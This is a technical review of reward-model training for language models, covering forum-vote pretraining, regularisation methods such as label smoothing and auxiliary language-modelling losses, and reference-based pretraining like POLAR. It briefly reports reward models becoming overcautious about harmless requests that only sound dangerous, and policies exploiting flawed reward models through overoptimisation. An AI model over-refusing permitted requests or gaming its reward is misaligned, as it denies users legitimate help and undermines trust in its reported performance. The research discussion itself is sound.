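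With more votes, the 7B model's loss rose on two of the objective tests: GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and a set of coding problems. A likely reason is that votes show which answer is right but not why. A network that can't follow the reasoning will learn other cues that correlate with votes, and those cues fail on hard questions. The 72B model had already learned enough to connect the votes with correctness. If this is right, forum pretraining mostly teaches a model to use what it learned from ordinary text, and won't make up for a weak starting network.

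The team's safety results, reported in an appendix, fit none of the three patterns. On RMB's harmlessness test, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. RM-Bench helps explain this because it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The models stayed good at recognising the dangerous requests, but late in training they became too cautious about the harmless ones. The team speculates that some of these requests, such as questions about weapons in a game, could have real uses. An explanation at least as likely is that voters on technical sites seldom have to decide whether a question should be answered.

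### Length and formatting

The subjective tests need the most explanation, since a reward model is meant to agree with human preferences. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to style. In forum data, the longer answer usually wins, so length is an easy cue to learn first. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of held-out forum pairs correctly when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Most of the later progress came from pairs in which length was misleading, where accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of training data while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about level.

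The team also measured how closely the model's choices followed length and formatting. At first the model favoured longer answers more strongly than the voters did. This excess shrank with more data and with larger models.

A model that cares less about length will disagree more often with judges who like long answers. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 both seem to. To correct for this, the team measured four features of each test answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They then replaced the model's margin with an adjusted one:

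R = αD + β · Z

Here D is the reward model's margin, Z lists the differences in the four features, and β contains a weight for each feature. The team chose α and β to minimize the loss on the test pairs. If the judges in a test prefer long answers, the weight on length accounts for that preference, so the reward model is no longer penalized for ignoring it.

The adjustment lowered the loss considerably on the Chatbot Arena votes and on GPT-4's choices, and the effect grew with model size and training data. After the adjustment, the 72B model also showed an advantage over the 7B model that was not visible in the raw figures, though it was still slightly behind on GPT-4's choices.

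Some of the test labels are also wrong. One Chatbot Arena prompt asks whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It need not, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user voted for an answer with a mistaken proof of the statement. The reward model gave that answer −1.84 and gave 0.76 to the other answer, which had a counterexample. Under the test's label, the model's margin is −2.60 and its loss is 2.67, nearly four times the loss from guessing. A few examples like this aren't enough to estimate how many such labels there are, but confident models incur a large loss on each one.

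### What style leaves unexplained

Even with the style adjustment, more votes did not improve the subjective results, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The hardest case for their account is HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labelled under strict quality control. The model's loss on HelpSteer2 didn't fall with more training, and the style adjustment made almost no difference there, so a preference for long answers can't be the cause.

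Overconfidence is another possible cause. If a model's margins widen as training continues, each label it gets wrong adds more to the loss, so the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. But α rescales the margins, which should remove most of this effect, and the adjusted losses still did not improve.

Disagreement among voters doesn't seem to set the limit either. The 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes. The Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which is about the same size, agreed with 77.3%. The two teams didn't test in exactly the same way, but a gap of more than 14 points suggests that a reward model can learn a good deal about these votes that it doesn't learn from StackExchange.

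Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the model card for the largest version, attributes this to subjective verdicts averaging many qualities. More training brings the model closer to the judges on some qualities and further from them on others, so overall agreement hardly changes. This explanation is plausible, and the length result is a clear example. However, the team has measured only length and formatting, and says that emotional and cultural preferences are much harder to isolate.

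Wang and colleagues conclude from this that progress in subjective areas depends more on better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences than on additional pretraining data, which favours the other side of the dispute. They also point out that developers can already check most objective qualities by other means, such as rules for maths and code or retrieval for facts. Forum pretraining therefore helps least where developers have no good substitute for a reward model. The adversarial results weaken this argument somewhat, because no simple rule can detect a fluent answer that misses the point.

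### Why both sides can claim the result

WorldPM uses only the ranking loss. Its loss on several tests was still falling after 15 million preference pairs, which suggests that reward models had been trained on too little data.

Supporters of pretraining can answer that what the model learned in the separate stage was general, since even the maths-only version did well on votes about general chat. Qwen recommends using the finished model as a starting point for fine-tuning, as developers do with pretrained language models.

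The model card responds to the objection that a comparison supplies too little information, which in this dataset is one bit for about 2,000 tokens of text. Qwen argues that just as a language model must learn a great deal about language to predict the next word well, a model that predicts 90% of preference labels must have learned something general about what people prefer. On this view, the labels must be reasonable and hard to predict, while denser or cleaner labels would only make learning faster. The adversarial results fit this argument, but the subjective results don't, because the same labels stopped helping early. The argument also assumes that 90% accuracy is achievable, which it may not be if many votes depend on timing or luck.

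WorldPM omits two comparisons that would make its result easier to interpret. Training on the votes and the purpose-made labels together in a single stage would show whether the order matters or only the amount of data. Training on the same 30 billion tokens of forum text with a language-modelling loss and no votes would show how much the votes add beyond the text.

It will also be hard to extend the curves much further with StackExchange data, because Wang and colleagues collected as many posts as they could and got 15 million pairs. They propose other forums and social media as the next sources, but Reddit and Quora did clearly worse than StackExchange in their comparison. Quora came close only after they used an existing reward model to filter out votes that contradicted its scores.

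## The case for regularisation instead of pretraining

Forum pretraining assumes that reward models are trained on too few comparisons. Their failures may instead come from fitting those comparisons too closely, so that chance patterns in the training labels affect how they score unfamiliar answers. In that case they need regularisation, which constrains the training developers already do, and a separate stage on millions of pairs would be an inefficient way to get it. Most of the methods below change the labels or add a term to the loss, and none needs more preference labels.

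### Why the ranking loss overfits

Suppose a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, which means the pairs are what statisticians call separable. Doubling all its scores doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. No finite scores minimise it, so the margins keep growing as long as training continues. A network with billions of parameters can separate most preference datasets if it sees them often enough, because it can memorise even the pairs with wrong labels.

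If each pair had many labels, the margins would stop growing on their own. When 73 of 100 annotators prefer one answer, the best margin is 1.0, because a larger one would increase the loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it reduced the loss on the other 73. But most pairs have a single label, so there are no dissenting labels to limit the margin, and the loss pushes it without limit towards the answer that one person chose.

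*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the fitted model scores it infinitely far above the first, and a policy that maximises the score will choose the third answer even though its true score is 0.

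With a fixed set of answers, the fitted scores approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, so the example depends on uneven coverage. Preference data for language models are an extreme case because each answer usually appears in only a few pairs. Reward models can still score an answer by using features it shares with other answers. Overfitting then mostly affects rare features. A phrase that happened to occur in a few winning answers may raise the score of every later answer that contains it.

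The problem also occurs outside language models. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) reports that the Bradley-Terry model severely overfits general paired-comparison data when comparisons are scarce.

A wide margin between two answers' scores does no harm by itself. If every score doubles, best-of-n still picks the same answer, and GRPO cancels the change by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A rising loss on held-out pairs may therefore mean only that the reward model is overconfident. Overfitting harms best-of-n or GRPO when it changes the order of the answers or the relative distances between their scores, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not fix that.

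### Early evidence and data smoothing

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all its comparisons into one dataset. Annotators had ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. With nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in a single pass. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that averaging the loss over those pairs also keeps prompts with many answers from dominating training.

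Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They first relabelled the pairs with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. The loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two passes over the training data.

Their theory also explains why early stopping works. If all answers start with equal scores, a single update moves each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. One lucky win therefore barely raises an answer's score, while hundreds of wins raise it much more.

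The remedy they propose, iterative data smoothing, softens the labels during training. After each pass, every label becomes a mixture of its old value and the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(margin)

In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.73 after the first pass, its label falls from 1 to 0.81. The model fits comparisons that have many similar examples in the data before their labels change much, but when there are few, the labels drift towards 0.5 first and the margin stays small. With this method, the held-out loss kept falling until training converged. The true reward of the resulting policy kept rising, whereas that of policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to fall after a few thousand steps.

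With this method, training must still stop at the right time. In the team's mathematical analysis, the scores and labels settle only when the margin is zero and the label is one half, so a long enough run would erase the learned preferences entirely. In the language-model experiments, the team also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, which is a form of early stopping. The labels in those experiments were generated by a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula, so they contained the same kind of random noise that the theory assumes.

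### Label smoothing as a limit on the margin

Ordinary label smoothing softens all labels by the same fixed amount. It treats each one as correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e. For a pair with margin d, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − e) log σ(d) − e log σ(−d)

Because log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + e × d

The first term is the ranking loss, and the second is a penalty that grows with the margin. The slope of the whole expression is σ(d) − 1 + e, which is zero when σ(d) = 1 − e. The minimum is therefore at

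d = ln((1 − e) / e)

For e = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. It falls from 0.69 at a margin of zero to 0.33 at 2.2, then rises to 0.51 at a margin of 5. Training now has a finite target, and confidence above 90% increases the loss.

Wang and colleagues derive this result for GRAM, where d is the difference between the raw scores for "A" and "B". They then varied e in their 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on RewardBench 1, the out-of-distribution test, was highest at e = 0.1, while in-distribution accuracy peaked at about 0.01. Values above 0.1 lowered both. The gap between the two peaks is what one would expect if regularisation removes patterns that help only on data like the training data.

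Smoothing modestly raised RewardBench 1 accuracy, from 82.1% to 83.6% in the 3-billion-parameter GRAM model and from 78.8% to 80.2% in a generative model without GRAM's first training stage. The gains were about equal, so smoothing and the first stage seem to help in different ways, although these are small differences between single runs. A more conventional version of smoothing, which probably spreads e over the whole vocabulary instead of only the two letters, raised accuracy by no more than 0.4 points in either model.

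Label smoothing also can't identify mislabelled pairs. For these pairs, the target margin is 2.2 in the wrong direction, which is still better than an infinite margin in that direction.

### Language modelling as a restraint

A language-modelling loss can also act as a regulariser. The network has to keep predicting text while it learns to score responses, so it can't freely discard the features it learned during pretraining.

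*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) provides an early example. A verifier resembles a reward model but estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The OpenAI team sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems and labelled each solution by its final answer. It trained the verifier to predict both these labels and the tokens of solutions. The team added the two losses and drew half of the training examples from each task, which meant repeating the original solutions about 100 times.

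The joint objective did better than training on correctness alone. Cobbe and colleagues' explanation, which is close to the argument for pretraining, is that the verifier learns more about the language of solutions and so should be better at telling them apart.

Other results in the same work fit the overfitting account. Verifiers did not help when the training set was small, probably because they memorised final answers before they learned what sound reasoning looks like. A verifier that gave one verdict per solution soon overfitted, while one that gave a verdict after every token was still improving late in training. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, brought the single-verdict verifier up to about the level of the per-token one. However, GPT-3 had not been pretrained with dropout, so the team first had to pretrain it further with dropout switched on.

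These verifiers learned from right-or-wrong labels with a squared-error loss, so the result doesn't directly concern the ranking loss. The closest test for reward models is in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

They start from a weakness in how developers build discriminative reward models. The new output layer begins with random weights, so its early updates can distort the pretrained features beneath it. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the original output layer for text next to the new one for scores. Both layers read the same hidden states, the internal values that the network computes for a text, and the model trains on a combined loss:

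loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss

The weight α is only 0.01 by default. The team tried three versions of the text loss:

- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains the text layer to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, measured against the original model.
- **DPO without a reference** does the same but leaves out the original model, which saves memory.
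- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning) trains the text layer only to make the preferred answer more probable.

The SFT version has an unusual form, −log σ(β log π), where π is the probability of the preferred answer and β is 0.1. For an answer of ordinary length, log π is a large negative number, so this is almost equal to −β log π, the usual language-modelling loss divided by ten. The team also tried the usual loss directly, and it worked best with α at 0.001, a tenth of the default, as expected from this approximation.

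### Results at 40,000 and 400,000 pairs

The main experiments used Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, and preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. One out-of-distribution test was HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other used human votes on answers to the MT-Bench questions. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Method | In-distribution, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | In-distribution, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
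|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new output layers only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ranking loss alone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| With label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Average of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| With DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| With DPO loss, no reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
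| With SFT loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

A reward model trained with the SFT loss on 40,000 pairs did better on both out-of-distribution tests than an ordinary one trained on 400,000. This is the best argument for regularisation in these experiments, because adding the SFT loss costs much less than collecting another 360,000 pairs. The ordinary model was still slightly ahead in-distribution, at 72.1% to 71.5%.

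The advantage shrank with more data. On HHH-Alignment, the SFT loss added 8.4 points at 40,000 pairs and 6.4 at 400,000. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger model, the gain on RewardBench 1 fell from 10.1 points to 3.2. Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a public set of about 700,000 pairs. Their model scored 87.0 on RewardBench 1, while an existing model with the same starting network and data scored 84.7.

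The main comparison on Gemma isn't quite fair, because the regularised models had a two-layer output for scores and the ordinary model had a single layer. This difference probably explains little of the gain, since the regularised version with a single layer also beat the ordinary model on RewardBench 1. All the models in the table except the frozen network used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. LoRA already limits how much the network can change, so the text loss might help more or less with full fine-tuning.

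The label-smoothing row warrants more caution because the formula in the appendix uses the same margin in both terms. This would multiply the ranking loss by 0.8 and leave the margin unrestrained. The formula may be a misprint, but if the code matches it, the experiment did not test label smoothing.

Averaging three reward models helped consistently, though it takes three times as much compute to train and run. Freezing the network was the weakest option at both sizes in the table. But with only 8,000 pairs, a frozen network scored 68.8% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 65.1% for a fully trainable one, even though the trainable one did better in-distribution. Here preference training seemed to damage features the network already had. The SFT loss raised the score to 71.9%, so it prevented the damage while letting the network adapt.

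The text loss also made the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels. When the team reversed a random 25% of the labels in a 20,000-pair training set, overoptimisation got worse with most of the other reward models, while the one with the text loss led to high true scores without a sharp decline. Reversing labels at random is a favourable test for any regulariser, because the errors follow no pattern the model could learn.

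### Restraint or pretraining under another name

A language-modelling loss could help a reward model by preserving what it knows or by teaching it something new about answers. In an experiment that bears on this, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred answers in that loss with text from RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers and books, using as many samples as there were preference pairs.

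| Text used in the additional loss | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 69.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| General pretraining text | 74.5 | 72.9 | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Preferred answers | 78.7 | 73.0 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

General text worked about as well as preferred answers in three of the four comparisons. Gemma had already trained on a huge amount of such text, so a few hundred thousand more samples can hardly have taught it much about judging chat answers. Most of the benefit in those cases probably comes from preserving the features Gemma had already learned.

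The exception is HHH-Alignment at 40,000 pairs, where general text gave only half the improvement. The rest may come from learning about prompts and answers, as supporters of pretraining would expect, and it appeared where labelled data were scarce. But this is one result on one test, and the team doesn't report how much such scores vary between runs.

The best value of α is also evidence for regularisation. Out-of-distribution accuracy was higher at intermediate values of α than at 0.1 or without the text loss. This evidence is weaker than the RedPajama result because a large α also leaves less weight for the ranking loss. The 2021 experiments on forum votes are also consistent with regularisation. The additional stage helped only with a language-modelling loss, which may have protected features that the votes would otherwise have distorted.

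The timing of the loss offers a cleaner test. A regulariser works only while the model is learning to rank, whereas knowledge gained in pretraining should remain useful after the language-modelling loss has been switched off. One could train four reward models from the same network on the same pairs:

1. The first trains with the ranking loss alone.
2. The second learns to predict prompts and answers, then trains with the ranking loss alone.
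3. A third trains with both losses at once, on the same amount of text as the second.
4. The last trains with the ranking loss and a penalty for moving its hidden states away from their original values, without any language modelling.

If the fourth model matched the third, regularisation would be enough to explain the benefit of the joint loss. If the second did better than the first, and improved further with more text, the earlier stage would be adding something that regularisation doesn't. Both could be true. Varying the amount of text helps separate the two effects because a regulariser should stop benefiting from more text once the features are preserved, while pretraining normally continues to improve with more data.

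GRAM resembles the second model and Yang's resembles the third. Wang and colleagues included a baseline with Yang's loss, but it was discriminative and GRAM is generative, so the two differ in architecture as well as training.

### Newer restraints and errors they cannot fix

*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes margins that adapt during training. It argues that a reward model should learn how far apart two answers are as well as which is better, and that ignoring the distance leads to overfitting on noisy data. Yang and colleagues had less success with a simpler version that required a larger gap when the dataset's ratings differed more. It helped on some tests and hurt on others.

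*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving too far from a prior distribution over preferences. The paper proves that the loss on each pair then has a single minimum at a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the margin has a finite target, as with label smoothing. The paper concludes that this guarantees protection from overoptimisation. That conclusion is too strong, because a reward model can have moderate margins everywhere and still rank a bad answer first, which a policy can exploit.

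Some errors come from surface cues that predict the preferred answer, rather than from noise. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies such cues in Skywork's 2024 preference data. If longer answers usually win in the training data, for example, they will also usually win in held-out pairs from the same source, so a model that relies on length will look well fitted on both. Label smoothing would limit the model's margins but leave the order of the answers the same, and an ensemble would average several models with the same bias.

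*Patterning in Practice* corrects the reward model by reweighting its training pairs. The method estimates how giving each pair more weight would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench, where style and correctness often conflict. It then calculates a weight for every pair and retrains the model with the ordinary ranking loss. Developers can use this method only if they have a test that exposes the cue, and reweighting is closer to data curation than to regularisation.

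This limits how far regularisation can replace other methods as datasets grow. Random label errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, and a model trained on each pair only once, as WorldPM's was, is unlikely to memorise them. But neither more data nor a single pass removes a systematic preference for length or confident wording. In the Skywork comparison of reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, no modified loss had a higher average score than the plain one, which is at least consistent with regularisation helping less when the labels are already fairly clean.

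## Pretraining on comparisons made without human judgement

Regularisation limits the harm from scarce or noisy labels, but it gives a reward model no new information about answers. Some researchers want reward models to learn more before training on any labels, from a task that would do for them what next-token prediction did for language models.

Dou and colleagues base their argument on the variety of things people want. A standard that ranks a set of answers often has an opposite that reverses the ranking, as when one user wants a short answer and another wants a full one. Preference labels tie the reward model to particular standards, and no dataset could cover them all. The model should therefore first use comparisons that favour no standard to learn how answers differ. A small labelled set can then teach it which differences matter.

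Two groups have pretrained reward models on comparisons made without human judgement. Dou and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, used 3.6 trillion tokens to compare answers from different language models, a method they call policy discriminative learning (POLAR). Fan and colleagues used 11 million tokens to compare passages of web text, in what they call a pilot study of "reward-based scaling".

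### The reward as a ratio of two policies

POLAR's justification comes from the mathematics of RLHF. The usual objective for a policy π is a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

average score − β × KL(π, π_init)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective, π*, has a known form:

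π*(y | x) = π_init(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two of those answers are compared. The rest depends only on how likely each policy is to write the answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and the optimal policy is ten times as likely as the initial one to write an answer. That answer scores 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23 more than one that both policies are equally likely to write.

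Every reward model therefore implies a target policy, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model is a policy discriminator, which measures how far one policy is from another. Any policy can serve as the target, so the model can be trained on policies that have nothing to do with human preferences.

The equation is exact, but the training method doesn't follow from it. The ratio compares the probabilities that two particular policies give to one answer, whereas POLAR learns whether two answers come from the same policy. Dou and colleagues describe this substitution as motivated by the equation. Unlike the ratio, a similarity score has no direction, so it falls when an answer differs from the target policy's answers, whether the answer is worse or better.

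### Training on three answers

Each pretraining example contains a prompt p, two answers a₁ and a₂ from one policy, and an answer b from another. The loss is

loss = −log σ(r(p, a₁, a₂) − r(p, a₁, b))

This is the ranking loss, except that the score also depends on a reference answer, a₁, which the model takes as input along with the prompt and the candidate. The model learns to give a₂ the higher score because a₂ has the same author as the reference.

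Most prompts are openings of 1 to 1,024 tokens from ordinary pretraining text. For each prompt, the team drew two policies at random from a pool of 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of another base model. Base models, which only continue text, wrote about 99% of the corpus, so the reward model was trained mainly on continuations of web pages and books, with comparatively few answers to instructions.

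The 7-billion-parameter version started from an InternLM2.5 language model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the additional stage was nearly as large as the original pretraining. It ran on 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting text generation.

Human judgement enters in a short second stage. Annotators ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third:

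loss = −log σ(r(p, best, second) − r(p, best, third))

This stage took 16 GPUs about half an hour.

Even after training, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model needs only the prompt and the answer being scored. To train policies, Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models write references for 1.25 million prompts. Each POLAR score therefore depends partly on a stronger model's answer. The team acknowledges this drawback and reports early signs that a reference from a similar prompt can also work.

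One of the paper's examples shows how strongly the reference affects the score. The prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer, 3. An identical answer scores 0.69, and a slight rewording scores −1.34. A correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.48, and a one-sentence answer of 2 scores −9.52. The wrong answer scores lowest, but two correct answers are more than seven points apart because one looks less like the reference.

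### Where POLAR's accuracy comes from

The team tested POLAR on RMB and on real user questions with answers ranked by annotators. The top-ranked answer served as the reference, and the model had to prefer the second-ranked answer to the third. POLAR-7B got 81.0% right on science and technology (STEM) questions, compared with a reported 54.8% for the leading baseline, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. It also averaged 5.8 points more than a fine-tuned version of WorldPM-72B, which is about ten times its size.

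Each baseline received the better of two settings, with the reference in its prompt or without it. However, none of them had trained with references, and the two with published results for both settings did worse on average with a reference. InternLM2-Reward-20B did better with one on STEM (60.7%) and creative writing (60.5%), so the best baseline results were somewhat higher than the headline figures.

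A fair test of pretraining needs a model trained to use references without the pretraining stage. Dou and colleagues trained such models on the same 150,000 examples, along with conventional models that had neither pretraining nor references.

| Reward model | STEM | Creative writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR, 1.8B | 79.8 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| 1.8B without pretraining | 75.0 | 81.6 | 72.6 |
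| 1.8B without pretraining or references | 59.5 | 57.9 | 63.3 |
| POLAR, 7B | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |
| 7B without pretraining | 77.4 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| 7B without pretraining or references | 54.8 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

At 7 billion parameters, the extra 3.6 trillion tokens of pretraining did not change average accuracy, while training with references raised it by 5.7 points. On STEM, references added 22.6 points and pretraining another 3.6. The percentages in the table are consistent with a STEM set of 84 questions, in which case 3.6 points is three questions. Pretraining raised the smaller model's average accuracy by 1.4 points.

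The large accuracy gains are therefore mostly evidence for using references. Dou and colleagues accept that the models without pretraining are competitive on these tests, and base their argument for pretraining on policy training, where those models did worse.

They also tested the 1.8B model before training it on any human rankings. It averaged 66.3%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. But an OpenAI embedding model, which only measured how similar each candidate's text was to the reference, averaged 65.5%. A model can therefore score well above chance on this test by measuring similarity to the best answer, even if it hasn't learned what makes an answer good.

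The claim about labelled data also needs correcting. The POLAR team contrasts its 150,000 labelled examples with the tens of millions used for other reward models, including about 40 million for Skywork's 8B model. But the Skywork model it tested was the 2024 version, which was trained on 80,000 pairs, so POLAR had nearly twice as many labelled examples as that baseline.

### What the scaling fit predicts

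If policy recognition is to play the part of next-token prediction, results should improve predictably with scale. Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and measured the loss on held-out examples. They fitted two power laws:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

N is the number of parameters and C is the amount of computation. Both formulas fit closely, with R² values of about 0.99. Under these formulas, making the model ten times as large lowers the loss by 9%, and using ten times the computation lowers it by 8%. Halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times as large. If N counts individual parameters, the loss falls from 0.42 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

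This loss measures how well the model recognises policies, not how well it agrees with people. Between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, POLAR's average preference accuracy rose by 2.3 points, while the versions without pretraining gained 3.9 points. Larger networks were better judges with or without pretraining, so the fit gives little reason to expect that better policy recognition would improve judgements.

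### Turning web text into comparisons

Fan and colleagues train a reward model without a pool of policies or reference answers. They cite ELECTRA, a 2020 method that pretrained networks to spot replaced words, as evidence that learning to tell real text from altered text is useful. They join their mathematical documents into one stream, cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens, and split each piece into an opening of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. The reward model then learns to pick each opening's true continuation from all the continuations in the batch.

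The 992 comparisons from a batch of 32 are not independent. Picking the right continuation out of 32 gives at most five bits of information, so the batch gives at most 160 bits, which is still five times the maximum from 32 ordinary preference pairs. The full budget of 11 million tokens yields about 7,200 pieces of text and 222,000 comparisons.

This method needs fewer labels but more computation, because the model must score all 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. Each piece of text passes through the network in 32 different pairings, so the network must process about 350 million tokens for 11 million tokens of text.

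Training Llama-3.2-3B raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 in maths, 5.4 in safety and 7.4 in the remaining domains. The gains outside maths are the most interesting because the training text contained no examples of a chatbot refusing a dangerous request or following precise instructions.

These figures are probably too favourable. Each is the highest gain at any point in training, and Fan and colleagues used the benchmark itself to find that point. The peaks also occur at different times, so in one variant every group of domains gained at least 1.7 points at its peak, but the overall score never gained more than 0.8. Scores also depend on the random starting weights of the scoring layer. Across five seeds, untrained models averaged about 26%, with a 95% interval from 22.3% to 29.7%. That interval is nearly as wide as the largest overall gain, and they list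 only one training seed per network.

### Batch size, text and splitting

The team varied one part of the method at a time. The figures are peak gains on RewardBench 2, in points.

| Version | Maths | Safety | Other domains | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Batch of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batch of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Batch of 32, different maths corpus | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
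| Batch of 32, split only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

Larger batches produce more comparisons from the same text, because a batch of 32 gives each opening 31 false continuations, while a batch of 8 gives it only 7. Performance on maths kept improving up to a batch size of 32, while the other domains gained little or nothing beyond 16. FineMath, the better of the two corpora, is also better for continued language-model pretraining, so the quality of the text matters even when nobody labels it.

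Where the team split the text had the largest effect. The overall gain was 7.7 points when splits could fall mid-sentence, but close to zero when they had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how difficult the false continuations were. Splitting only between sentences meant discarding many passages, so a batch contained unrelated texts and the model could identify the true continuation by its topic. Without that restriction, neighbouring passages from one document often shared a batch, and the model could no longer rely on topic alone.

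This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. An opening that stops mid-sentence also gives the model a grammatical clue to its continuation. Keeping the mid-sentence splits while shuffling passages between batches would separate the two effects.

### Score centring

The team also added a penalty that keeps scores close to zero. Web text is a noisy source of comparisons, and the ranking loss alone would keep widening the margins on all of them. Score centring adds

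c × (score of true continuation² + average of squared scores of false continuations)

to the loss, with c = 0.01. For a single comparison with margin d, the penalty is smallest when the two scores are d/2 and −d/2, and the total loss is then

loss = −log σ(d) + c × d²/2

With c at 0.01, this has its minimum at a margin of about 3.4, or a preference probability of 97%. Score centring therefore regularises by giving the margin a finite target, as label smoothing does. In training, the average margin settled at around 4.

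On RewardBench 2, centring raised the peak overall gain from 6.4 to 7.7 points, but maths, safety and the other domains each had slightly higher peaks without it. Centring made a clearer difference to best-of-n, where each reward model chose among Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At the best value of n, the centred model improved accuracy by more than 5 points over the same model before training, while the uncentred one improved it by 2.8. As n grew, the centred model's accuracy rose and levelled off, while the uncentred model's peaked at a small n and then declined until it was worse than choosing at random.

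Fan and colleagues suggest that centring prevents scores from drifting and removes false extremes. Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score for each prompt, so its choice isn't affected by drift between prompts or by shrinking all the scores uniformly. Centring must therefore have changed the order of the answers. Removing false extremes is the likelier explanation, because a squared penalty penalises very large scores most. The evidence covers one task and one policy.

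### Recognition and judgement

Despite these gains, the resulting reward models are weak. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B scores 36.2% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25% and the Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size scores 74.7%. Fan and colleagues' best model reaches 57.0%, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that already did better before this training. The low scores may partly reflect the small training budget of 11 million tokens, about 330,000 times smaller than POLAR's. Accuracy was still rising up to that budget, but nobody has shown how much further it would rise with more tokens.

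A deeper objection is that a perfect solution to the training task might still be a poor judge. Li and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, work out what the ranking loss rewards when the false answers are independent of the prompt. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the ideal score is

log(p(y | x) / p(y))

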